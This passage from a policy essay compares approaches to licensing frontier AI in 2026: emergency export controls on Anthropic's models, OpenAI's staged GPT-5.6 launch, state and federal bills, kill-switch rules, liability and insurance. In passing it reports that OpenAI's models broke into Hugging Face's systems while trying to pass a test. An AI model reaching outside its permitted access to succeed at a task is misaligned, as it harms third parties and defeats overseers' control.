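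The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 but kept Fable 5 blocked. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

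Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller program that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming work than before. CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong in CAISI's view, it is hard to see why the models had to be withdrawn while Anthropic improved them.

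### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing a new family of models, GPT-5.6, during the same weeks. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to limit the launch. OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed the release with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). TechSpot, citing The Information, wrote that the administration would approve the first customers case by case.

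On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this as a short-term step taken at the government's request and argues that it should not become the long-term default, because it keeps good tools from the people who need them. In OpenAI's tests, Sol, the strongest of the three models, could identify bugs in Chromium and Firefox but could not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. The company judged that Sol fell below the highest danger level in its safety rules, though it admitted that tests could not capture every use.

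OpenAI executives told reporters at the 26 June briefing that the voluntary framework meant to govern such requests was not ready, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Over the next two weeks, Altman negotiated the wider release directly with senior officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made many changes during the talks, which Altman called a "collaborative back and forth". The models went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

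This intervention was much gentler than the one against Anthropic. OpenAI lost less than two weeks, had no product withdrawn and kept working with its partners throughout. Supporters of executive decisions can fairly cite it as an example of flexibility. But Altman had seen two weeks earlier what the Commerce Department could do to a competitor.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

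Some of the plan's contents leaked, including an exemption for cheaper open models, which Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. In September a coalition of groups from left and right asked for the plan to be published. One reason was that secrecy favours the large companies that have already read the rules, as Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

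The framework's text was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that the public did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 before its launch. In December 2026, American policy on releases still depended on the June order, the August framework and the powers that Lutnick had reserved. No federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

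### Whether "de facto licensing" is a fair name

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case for the term "licensing". It argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, because the president now sets the standards for a model and decides who gets it first and when the public may have it. The think tank regards the export controls as an implicit threat that makes every later request hard to refuse.

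The administration rejects this description. When Axios reported on 8 July that OpenAI had received a green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the official said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases, and that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary. Fortune reported that OpenAI itself had spoken of a green light from the government's leadership.

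The term is too weak for Anthropic's two models. Between 12 and 30 June, the company needed a licence to offer them to foreign users and faced criminal penalties if it did so without one. The White House issued its denial after those controls had ended, and the denial is hard to reconcile with them.

GPT-5.6 is a more borderline case. Nobody has published an order to OpenAI, and the company might have been able to release the models on 26 June without breaking any law. But release would have carried a large commercial risk, because the government had just shown that it could remove a model within hours, using a legal theory that a court would take much longer to examine. A request from an official who has that power and is also approving customers one by one works much like a licence condition.

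There is less evidence about the framework itself. It would not be a licence if companies lent their models to government testers for 30 days and then released them whatever the testers found. CAISI had run voluntary tests under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for nearly two years, and few people called those licences. The framework would become one if officials routinely told companies to wait and the companies always obeyed. The public record contains two clear interventions, both from June, and the rules that would show whether they were exceptional remain secret. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened in June, but applying it to the whole system is still a prediction.

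Neither episode was approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, since no rule specified which experiments either company had to perform. Anthropic had performed many experiments with government testers before launching Fable 5, but this testing did not protect it. Companies have less reason to spend heavily on testing when good results offer little assurance about the executive's decision.

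The missing criteria are a more serious problem because officials could favour some companies over others. In February, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over contract terms, and Just Security noted that some people therefore suspected the government of singling the company out. Officials also slowed OpenAI two weeks later, although they had no such dispute with it, which is some evidence against that suspicion. But they threatened Anthropic with prosecution and only made a request to OpenAI, and the government has not publicly explained the difference.

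### The two countries compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Departmental rules of 2023, under laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information | An executive order for the voluntary framework; a 2018 export control law for the June order |
| Published criteria | A public standard with sample sizes and pass marks; officials' own test questions are not public | Classified benchmarks and thresholds; an unpublished framework |
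| Appeal | None in the Measures; general administrative law allows review | None in the order or the June letters; a customer's lawsuit over the export controls |
| Scope | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Models with strong cyber capabilities; the June order covered all foreign nationals |
| Main danger examined | Forbidden or discriminatory content | Cyberattacks |

China's system is better than the American one at publishing its criteria. A start-up in Hangzhou can read the standard, build its question banks and estimate its chance of passing, whereas one in Denver has to ask the government whether its model is covered and, in the autumn of 2026, could read neither the threshold nor the framework. Publishing the criteria does not make China's decisions fair, since many of the criteria exist to protect the Communist Party from criticism, and clear rules also make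 censorship more efficient.

Companies have weak means of appeal in both countries. A Chinese provider could in principle go to court or ask a higher authority to reconsider a decision, but it would be challenging the regulator that will judge its next product. The American order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The 2018 export control law also exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual grounds for judicial review, so challengers can mainly argue only that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. American courts are more independent than Chinese ones, but in June the dispute ended before they could have much effect.

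Because the two systems differ in scope, each government would miss risks that the other tests for. A chatbot that avoids every forbidden subject but can break into a hospital's computers would do well on China's published tests. The NSA's benchmark would presumably detect that ability, but it would not flag a model that gave dangerous medical advice or ranked job applicants by race. Both systems also concentrate on release. The Chinese Measures do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and the order does not require an American developer to tell anybody about a model it keeps to itself.

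The United States could remove much of the uncertainty without giving up speed or secrecy. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department, once it has identified the technical features that worry it, could publish a control under an existing holding category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know which capabilities required a licence, and officials could still keep the test questions and the intelligence behind them classified.

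## The case for judging the developer rather than the model

Even with a published list of dangerous capabilities, American officials would still judge one model at a time. Some people argue that officials should instead supervise the company that makes the models. The best-known case for this is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI that year, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale.

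Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish a law's trigger, the fact that brings somebody under it, from its target, the thing it regulates. In the EU's rules on systemic risk, a model's training compute is the trigger and the model itself is the main target. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead use a feature of the company as the trigger, such as its spending on AI research and development. The law would then regulate how the company handles risk in everything it does.

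One reason to judge the developer is that models change so often, a difficulty Carpenter and Ezell raised about drug-style approval. Heron's developer might update Heron every month, train a cheaper model on its answers and connect both to a web browser, but the company and most of its managers and procedures would stay the same. Training compute has also become a poorer guide to a model's danger, because much of a model's ability now comes from reasoning at length after training, and a small model can learn a good deal from a large one's output.

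Much of the risk also arises inside the company, before there is a finished product to check. An examiner could ask who controls access to the model's parameters and who verifies that a test network is really closed. The answers might reveal the weaknesses that lead to thefts and to accidents like Anthropic's.

Supervision of this kind is practical because few companies can afford to train frontier models. A bank examiner who returns every year learns which managers answer honestly and which problems recur, and an AI examiner could do the same at five or ten developers. It would not cover universities or most start-ups.

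One weakness of the comparison with banks is that AI developers have no equivalent of capital. Bank supervisors can calculate roughly how much a bank could lose before its depositors suffer, and can require it to hold more capital. Without such a measure, an examiner of AI developers has to rely much more on judgement.

### Small developers and bad models

The hardest objection is that a small company could build something dangerous. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost $125 million in three years, and a company well below any sensible spending threshold could train it. Open-weight models make this even easier, since a small team can download one and remove its safeguards. Under a draft statute by Ball, anyone who substantially modifies a model's parameters is the developer of the result. That makes clear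 who is responsible, but no agency could send examiners to thousands of such developers.

Supporters reply that new dangerous abilities will usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, so watching those companies gives the government time to prepare before the abilities become cheap to develop. This is persuasive for new abilities, but watching the biggest spenders offers no protection once an ability has spread. Supporters also say that legislators can add a second trigger, based on compute or measured capabilities, to catch an unusual small developer. That is sensible, but it brings back some of the difficulty of classifying models that entity-based regulation was meant to avoid.

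Another objection is that a company with excellent procedures can still release a bad model. Its risk committee may meet every month, keep thorough records and approve a system that helps people make nerve gas. Supporters answer that examiners could test some of the company's models as well as review its paperwork, just as bank examiners read a sample of loan files to see whether the credit policy works. This makes the approach much stronger, but it also means that the regulator needs good tests of models. The case for judging developers therefore depends partly on evidence that good governance predicts safe products.

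### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three American states already place duties on frontier developers. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026, and all three were law by October, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The laws are similar. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they place their main duties on large developers, which in California means those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it protects the model's parameters and who inside the company is responsible. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish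 a report with each new frontier model, covering the model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments.

The table shows the main differences, which come from Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
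| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Compulsory |
| Filing on ownership with a state agency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A developer can finish its tests, publish its report and release the model on the same day, and no official has the power to make it wait. Developers also set their own risk thresholds, so a company could openly adopt a reckless framework and comply with it. The penalties come afterwards, and they are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that California counts as large.

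The laws are mild partly because stronger ones failed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals all stalled, while those that resembled what leading companies already did passed. Legislators in New York and California tried to make outside evaluation compulsory but dropped the requirement from the final versions of their bills.

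### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed putting much of this into federal law. Their draft would also have suspended some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a narrower and tougher bill, followed in July. The House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page.

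The bill sorts companies into tiers by compute, revenue and spending. Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It becomes a large frontier developer if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. The thresholds for a very large frontier developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. The bill counts affiliated companies together, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

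In this example, three companies have crossed the compute threshold. Ossian is a research laboratory with rich backers and no products, Calder makes coding tools, and the third company develops Heron.

| Company | Revenue, past 36 months | AI spending, past 36 months | Tier | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ossian | None | $12 billion | Frontier developer | A public report with each release; incident reports within 72 hours |
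| Calder | $900 million | $1.8 billion | Large | A published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Heron's developer | $30 billion | $70 billion | Very large | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

Ossian's row in the table shows what looks like a mistake in the bill. Ossian spends more than six times as much as Calder, but because it has no revenue it needs no safety framework and no auditor. If it never releases a model, it doesn't have to publish a report either. The revenue test presumably exists to spare start-ups, but a start-up that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor. Dropping the test would close the gap.

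The bill also handles small but dangerous developers badly, because officials can raise its thresholds but not lower them. If a much smaller training run becomes enough to produce a dangerous model, Congress will have to pass another law.

Its rule on incidents is better. A developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody has been hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion within three days.

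### Auditors and licensed assessors

Calder's yearly audit mainly checks whether it has followed its own framework. If Calder has promised in the framework to run a hacking test before every release, the auditor looks for the results. The auditor also examines whether the senior people responsible have real authority. Neither Calder nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so Calder couldn't satisfy the auditor by promising nothing.

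It is harder to judge whether the framework, governance and safeguards of Heron's developer are good enough. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would make that judgement. To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan that sets out its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary grants the licence only after finding the plan adequate and the IVO independent of the AI industry.

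The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO departs seriously from its plan, loses its independence or keeps using obsolete methods. The IVO also loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had failed to act. This exception gives the IVO a good reason to record the faults it finds. But the bill protects it from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The developer chooses and pays its IVO, and the bill relies on disclosure rules and a yearly review by Congress's auditors to control this conflict of interest.

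The IVO can see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, and its work covers models that the company uses only internally. It reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has another seven to say whether the plan is enough. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within a week.

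The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. Even if officials issued that licence on the day they finished the rules, the deadline would fall about 18 months after the bill became law.

### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

The IVO measures the company against what the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". To meet this standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if the model helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped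 its developer's or user's control.

In money terms, the benefits B have to exceed p × L, where p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose Heron would bring $60 billion in benefits and the worst case is a loss of $1 trillion. Heron then passes as long as p is below 6 per cent. Few people would knowingly accept a 5 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, but this test allows it, and the permitted risk rises with the model's benefits. Drug reviewers also weigh benefits against risks, but a patient who takes a risky drug stands to gain from it, whereas the people harmed by a cyberattack may never have used Heron. Capping p regardless of the benefits would fix the worst of these problems.

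Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill lets the company weigh the costs and benefits and decide whether to release the model, even though the company has a strong incentive to go ahead. The IVO can disagree but cannot veto the release. The bill would fine the company up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but it lists no fine for rejecting the IVO's advice. If Heron's developer replied that it intended to do nothing, the IVO could only record that the response was inadequate.

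The exception is an emergency. If the IVO concludes that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A serious danger still a year away would not qualify.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral. This power covers every frontier developer, including Ossian. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue another like it without materially different facts.

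To continue, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that sets out the evidence. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can mean up to ten years in prison.

Anthropic would have had clearer rights under this procedure than it had in June. It would have received the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have had to show at a hearing that adequate evidence supported the order. But the Secretary also appoints the hearing officer, and no court can review a provisional order except on constitutional grounds. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and an order of the same length under this bill could end before a judge had looked at the facts.

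A final order goes to the federal district court in Washington, which must review it quickly and can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The model stays restricted during the review unless the court decides otherwise.

The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule is meant to prevent improvised measures, but it might not have stopped the June letter. Lutnick's stated worry was foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could argue that this is a separate ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

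### The revised bill and the SAFE AI Act

The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reports related to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defended the ban as a way to replace a patchwork of state laws with a single national standard.

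Trahan released a revised version without this restriction on 19 November, but Obernolte has not joined it so far. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the two are still talking. The revised bill keeps the IVOs and the power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, so the assessors would still largely decide what is adequate.

Three other members of the House published the outline of a competing bill on the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, with compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers. States could adopt stronger rules. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said developers should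 be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

The full draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and it goes much further than Trahan's bill. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Most of these rules would start after 18 months, but the emergency powers would apply almost at once.

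The draft combines the two schools: evaluators would work inside the firm, as examiners do at the largest banks, but would test its models. This does more than either the state laws or the FRONTIER Act to answer the objection that a developer with good procedures can still produce a bad model.

Developers may get their first outside inspectors before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has set 31 December as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

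### A required off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or fully shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so when a system threatened catastrophic harm, starting with a slowdown if that was enough. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the records for investigators.

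Requiring a company to be able to stop its AI system is a good kind of rule because an inspector can check compliance. The inspector can ask the company to stop the system and time how long it takes, whereas judging whether a risk committee has enough authority is a matter of opinion. The rule does little about open-weight models once other people have copies, and a strict reading might prevent a covered developer from publishing a model's weights.

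The bill would also conflict with the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The bill would let Homeland Security order shutdowns, while the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department's procedure the only lawful one for imminent catastrophic risks. Congress would have to choose between them or add a cross-reference.

### From duties to permission

The July bill already contains a very weak entry condition. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. But the statement only gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Under Secretary cannot reject it on the grounds that the company is unsafe. The penalty for not having one is $10,000 a day, which Heron's developer earns in about half a minute.

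A short amendment could turn this filing into something like a bank charter. The company would need a favourable IVO opinion to register, and its registration would lapse if that opinion lapsed. New York and Illinois could do much the same with their ownership filings by requiring a state official to accept the company's safety framework first. California has no such filing, so its legislature would have to create one. The Kill Switch Act would become an entry condition if a developer had to pass a shutdown drill before launching a covered system.

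The draft SAFE AI Act is already close to approval regulation. Whether it qualifies depends mainly on what happens when the evaluators haven't finished. It creates approval regulation if the company has to wait for an answer, but works more like the American drug law of 1938 if the company can go ahead unless the Secretary objects. There is no such doubt about Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime in which every advanced model needs approval before release.

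A developer's licence is harder to enforce than a licence for a single model. If a regulator refuses a new model, customers can keep using the old one. Revoking a company's licence would cut off all its customers at once, including hospitals and banks that had come to depend on it. Officials would hesitate to do this, and the company would know it. The threat would be more credible if officials could freeze new releases while existing services continued.

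## The case against entry conditions

Many lawyers, programmers and computer scientists would rather have no AI licence than one that officials are afraid to revoke. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has long defended this position, which he calls permissionless innovation. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with a "mother, may I" approach to policy, in which inventors need approval before they create anything. The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* gives Thierer's test, which is that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

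Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that European rules treat entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" of some theoretical future crime. Thierer still wants governments to enforce existing law against harmful uses of AI after they occur. If an employer's program rejects applicants because of their race, for example, civil rights law covers the decision just as if a manager had made it. Thierer would even accept Congress giving CAISI more authority and money to oversee the safety of frontier models.

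Sexton replies that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Cars are a poor example, because carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, which is close to what Thierer wants for AI.

Opponents became more vocal in May 2026, when the White House was considering a formal approval process for new models. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepted that worries about Claude Mythos were legitimate but called approval the wrong response. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, predicted that compulsory vetting would do little for security and would harm competition.

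Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more limited case that month in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accept that precaution is sometimes right, but they think an intervention needs more justification if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order against Anthropic did all three, and a licensing law passed by Congress would do the first two.

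Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute reaches a similar ranking in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). Londoño expects that industry would capture a licensing agency and that politicians would use it to punish companies they dislike, but thinks the informal system of summer 2026 may be worse than an FDA for AI, because a formal agency has to give technical reasons that companies can contest. Londoño therefore wants Congress to pass a law, mainly to limit what officials may do.

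### Harm depends on use

Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) makes the opponents' main argument, which is that a model's risk depends on how and where it is used. Suppose two people ask Heron to find faults in the same hospital booking program. One works for the hospital and repairs the faults, while the other uses them to demand a ransom. Heron gives both the same answer. Whether anyone is harmed depends on who asked, how quickly the hospital repairs its software and whether it kept a backup. An examiner who has only the model can't see any of these things. Opponents conclude that nobody can certify a general model as safe, just as no official could certify a kitchen knife as safe.

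Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the history of fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of strange inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers have found software faults at a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them. A regulator who judged them only by their ability to find faults might have banned them. But they became a standard tool of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Biological attacks depend even more on what happens outside the model. An attacker must buy materials, get access to equipment and master techniques that are hard to learn from text, and the authorities can intervene at each step.

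Supporters of approval can reply that a regulator need only refuse models that would do far more damage than good across their likely users, and need not certify a model as harmless in every use. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker can use a new ability at once, while a hospital has to buy a product, train its staff and satisfy its lawyers. For some dangers, the user hardly matters. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test, though nobody had asked them to attack the company. The argument from use is therefore strong against a certificate of safety but much weaker against a power to block models for a few named dangers, provided that tests can detect those dangers.

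The argument also supports the EU's approach more than its American critics might like. If harm depends on use, a government has good reason to regulate tools that rank job applicants and to leave spam filters alone. Thierer opposes compulsory audits and impact assessments even for hiring tools, and would rely on existing discrimination law instead. That position requires the further argument that courts deal with discrimination better than checks before sale do.

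### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard analysis of the choice between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Let x be what a firm spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident, and L the loss from an accident. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes will choose x to minimise x + p(x)L. This is also the total cost to society, so the firm takes the right amount of care without an official telling it how much to take.

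This result depends on conditions that often do not hold. Shavell gave four tests for choosing between liability and prior regulation. Liability works better when the firm knows more than the regulator about the risk and the cost of reducing it. Prior regulation works better when the firm could not pay for the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue. Liability is usually cheaper to administer, because courts deal only with firms that cause harm, while a regulator has to check every firm.

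The table applies these tests to the CV-screening tool from Ghent and to a frontier model.

| Test | CV-screening tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The maker knows its data and scores best. Favours liability | The developer knows the model, but intelligence agencies know more about likely attackers. No clear winner |
| Ability to pay | Each applicant's loss is modest, and the employer may be liable too. Favours liability | No developer could pay for a catastrophe. Favours prior regulation |
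| Likelihood of suit | Rejected applicants rarely learn how the tool scored others. Favours prior regulation | Victims may never learn which model an attacker used. Favours prior regulation |
| Administrative cost | Officials would have to check thousands of tools, most of them harmless. Favours liability | Officials would have to check a handful of developers. Makes prior regulation affordable |

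The ability to pay matters most for frontier models. A firm whose assets A are less than L can lose only A, so it minimises x + p(x)A instead. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in a thousand. The safeguard saves society $1 billion on average, so it is well worth buying. But a developer with assets of $100 billion would save itself only $100 million on average, and might decide not to buy it.

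How likely a developer is to be sued depends on the kind of harm. Hugging Face could identify the company whose models had entered its systems. But if a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack and deletes the conversation, the victims may never identify the developer, and a court may blame the criminal alone. If the model is open-weight, the developer may not know about the use either.

On these tests, the case against entry conditions is stronger for the CV tool than for the frontier model. Even for the CV tool, liability fails the test of whether the firm is likely to be sued, though random inspections could fix much of that without checking every tool before sale. Shavell recommended combining liability with regulation, and warned that if compliance with regulation always protected a firm from lawsuits, the firm would do no more than the rules required.

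Amodei takes the same position in a new essay quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026), where he wrote that liability alone cannot ensure safety and that regulation should be added to it. He also went further than in June, proposing that the government could block dangerous models from internal training and use, as well as from sale. Reason, a libertarian magazine, answered that he had forgotten that the government had already made arbitrary and secret decisions against his own company. That is a good reason to limit officials' discretion, but a developer would still be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

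### Insurance

Insurance could cover some of the harm that a developer might cause but couldn't afford to pay for. Because insurers pay for accidents, they have reason to inspect developers, charge careless ones more and refuse the worst. They can also adjust their prices as they learn, much faster than a legislature can change a law.

But insurance also gives a firm less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh the carelessness its cover encourages. Critics have documented insurers that underpriced cover to win customers, or that taught clients to tick boxes and hide information.

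Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects insurance to help most where an accident hurts people who aren't the developer's customers. Customers abandon a product that injures them, but they may keep buying from a company whose model has helped someone attack a power station. Trout doesn't expect useful insurance for frontier AI to appear by itself, and proposes a narrow legal duty to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. The proposal would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because they transfer no risk to anyone else.

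If a developer may not operate without such a policy, the policy is an entry condition, and the insurer decides who may enter the market. Some opponents would still prefer this to a government licence, because an insurer loses money when it is wrong. But in the worst cases, such as a trillion-dollar loss, the developer could not pay in full, and probably no private insurer could either.

### Stronger defences

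Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms spread across the early internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, software makers paid people to report faults, tested their programs automatically and released fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor want to extend this work to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which could use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures would help whether an attacker used an approved model, a stolen model or no model at all.

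Some opponents of entry conditions admit that earlier technological transitions were painful, and that for a while teenagers could bring down leading websites. They also admit that the American government is bad at carrying out alternatives that need money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies. Restricting a few companies is easier because the president can do it alone.

This admission weakens the case for relying on resilience instead of release rules. A rural hospital that has not replaced its old software in ten years will not do so in the month before a new model comes out. A limited release to defenders can give it some of the time it needs, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that voluntary pre-deployment tests could help in this way. They oppose relying mainly on restriction, because a cheaper way to train models could then remove the only protection all at once.

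### Open-weight and foreign models

That danger leads to the argument that a national rule won't stop developers elsewhere from building the same capabilities. Nuclear controls work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to monitor. But the main techniques for building AI are public, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best ones. Anthropic's tests in June fit this estimate, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that had led to the order against Fable 5.

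A government that wanted to stop the leak would have to keep adding restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether supporters of approval would also restrict open-weight models, or the movement of researchers between countries. According to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Thierer thinks preventing unlicensed training would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and doubts China would follow the same rules. Belfield's proposal to control access to advanced chips is the best answer, because chips are physical objects and few companies make them. But chip controls work better against large training runs than against copying a finished model.

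Developers of open models also object that some licence conditions would ban such models in practice, even if the law never mentioned them. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company, but the developer then cannot monitor users or keep filters switched on, and so could not meet a licence condition that required either. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) makes a similar accusation, suspecting Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

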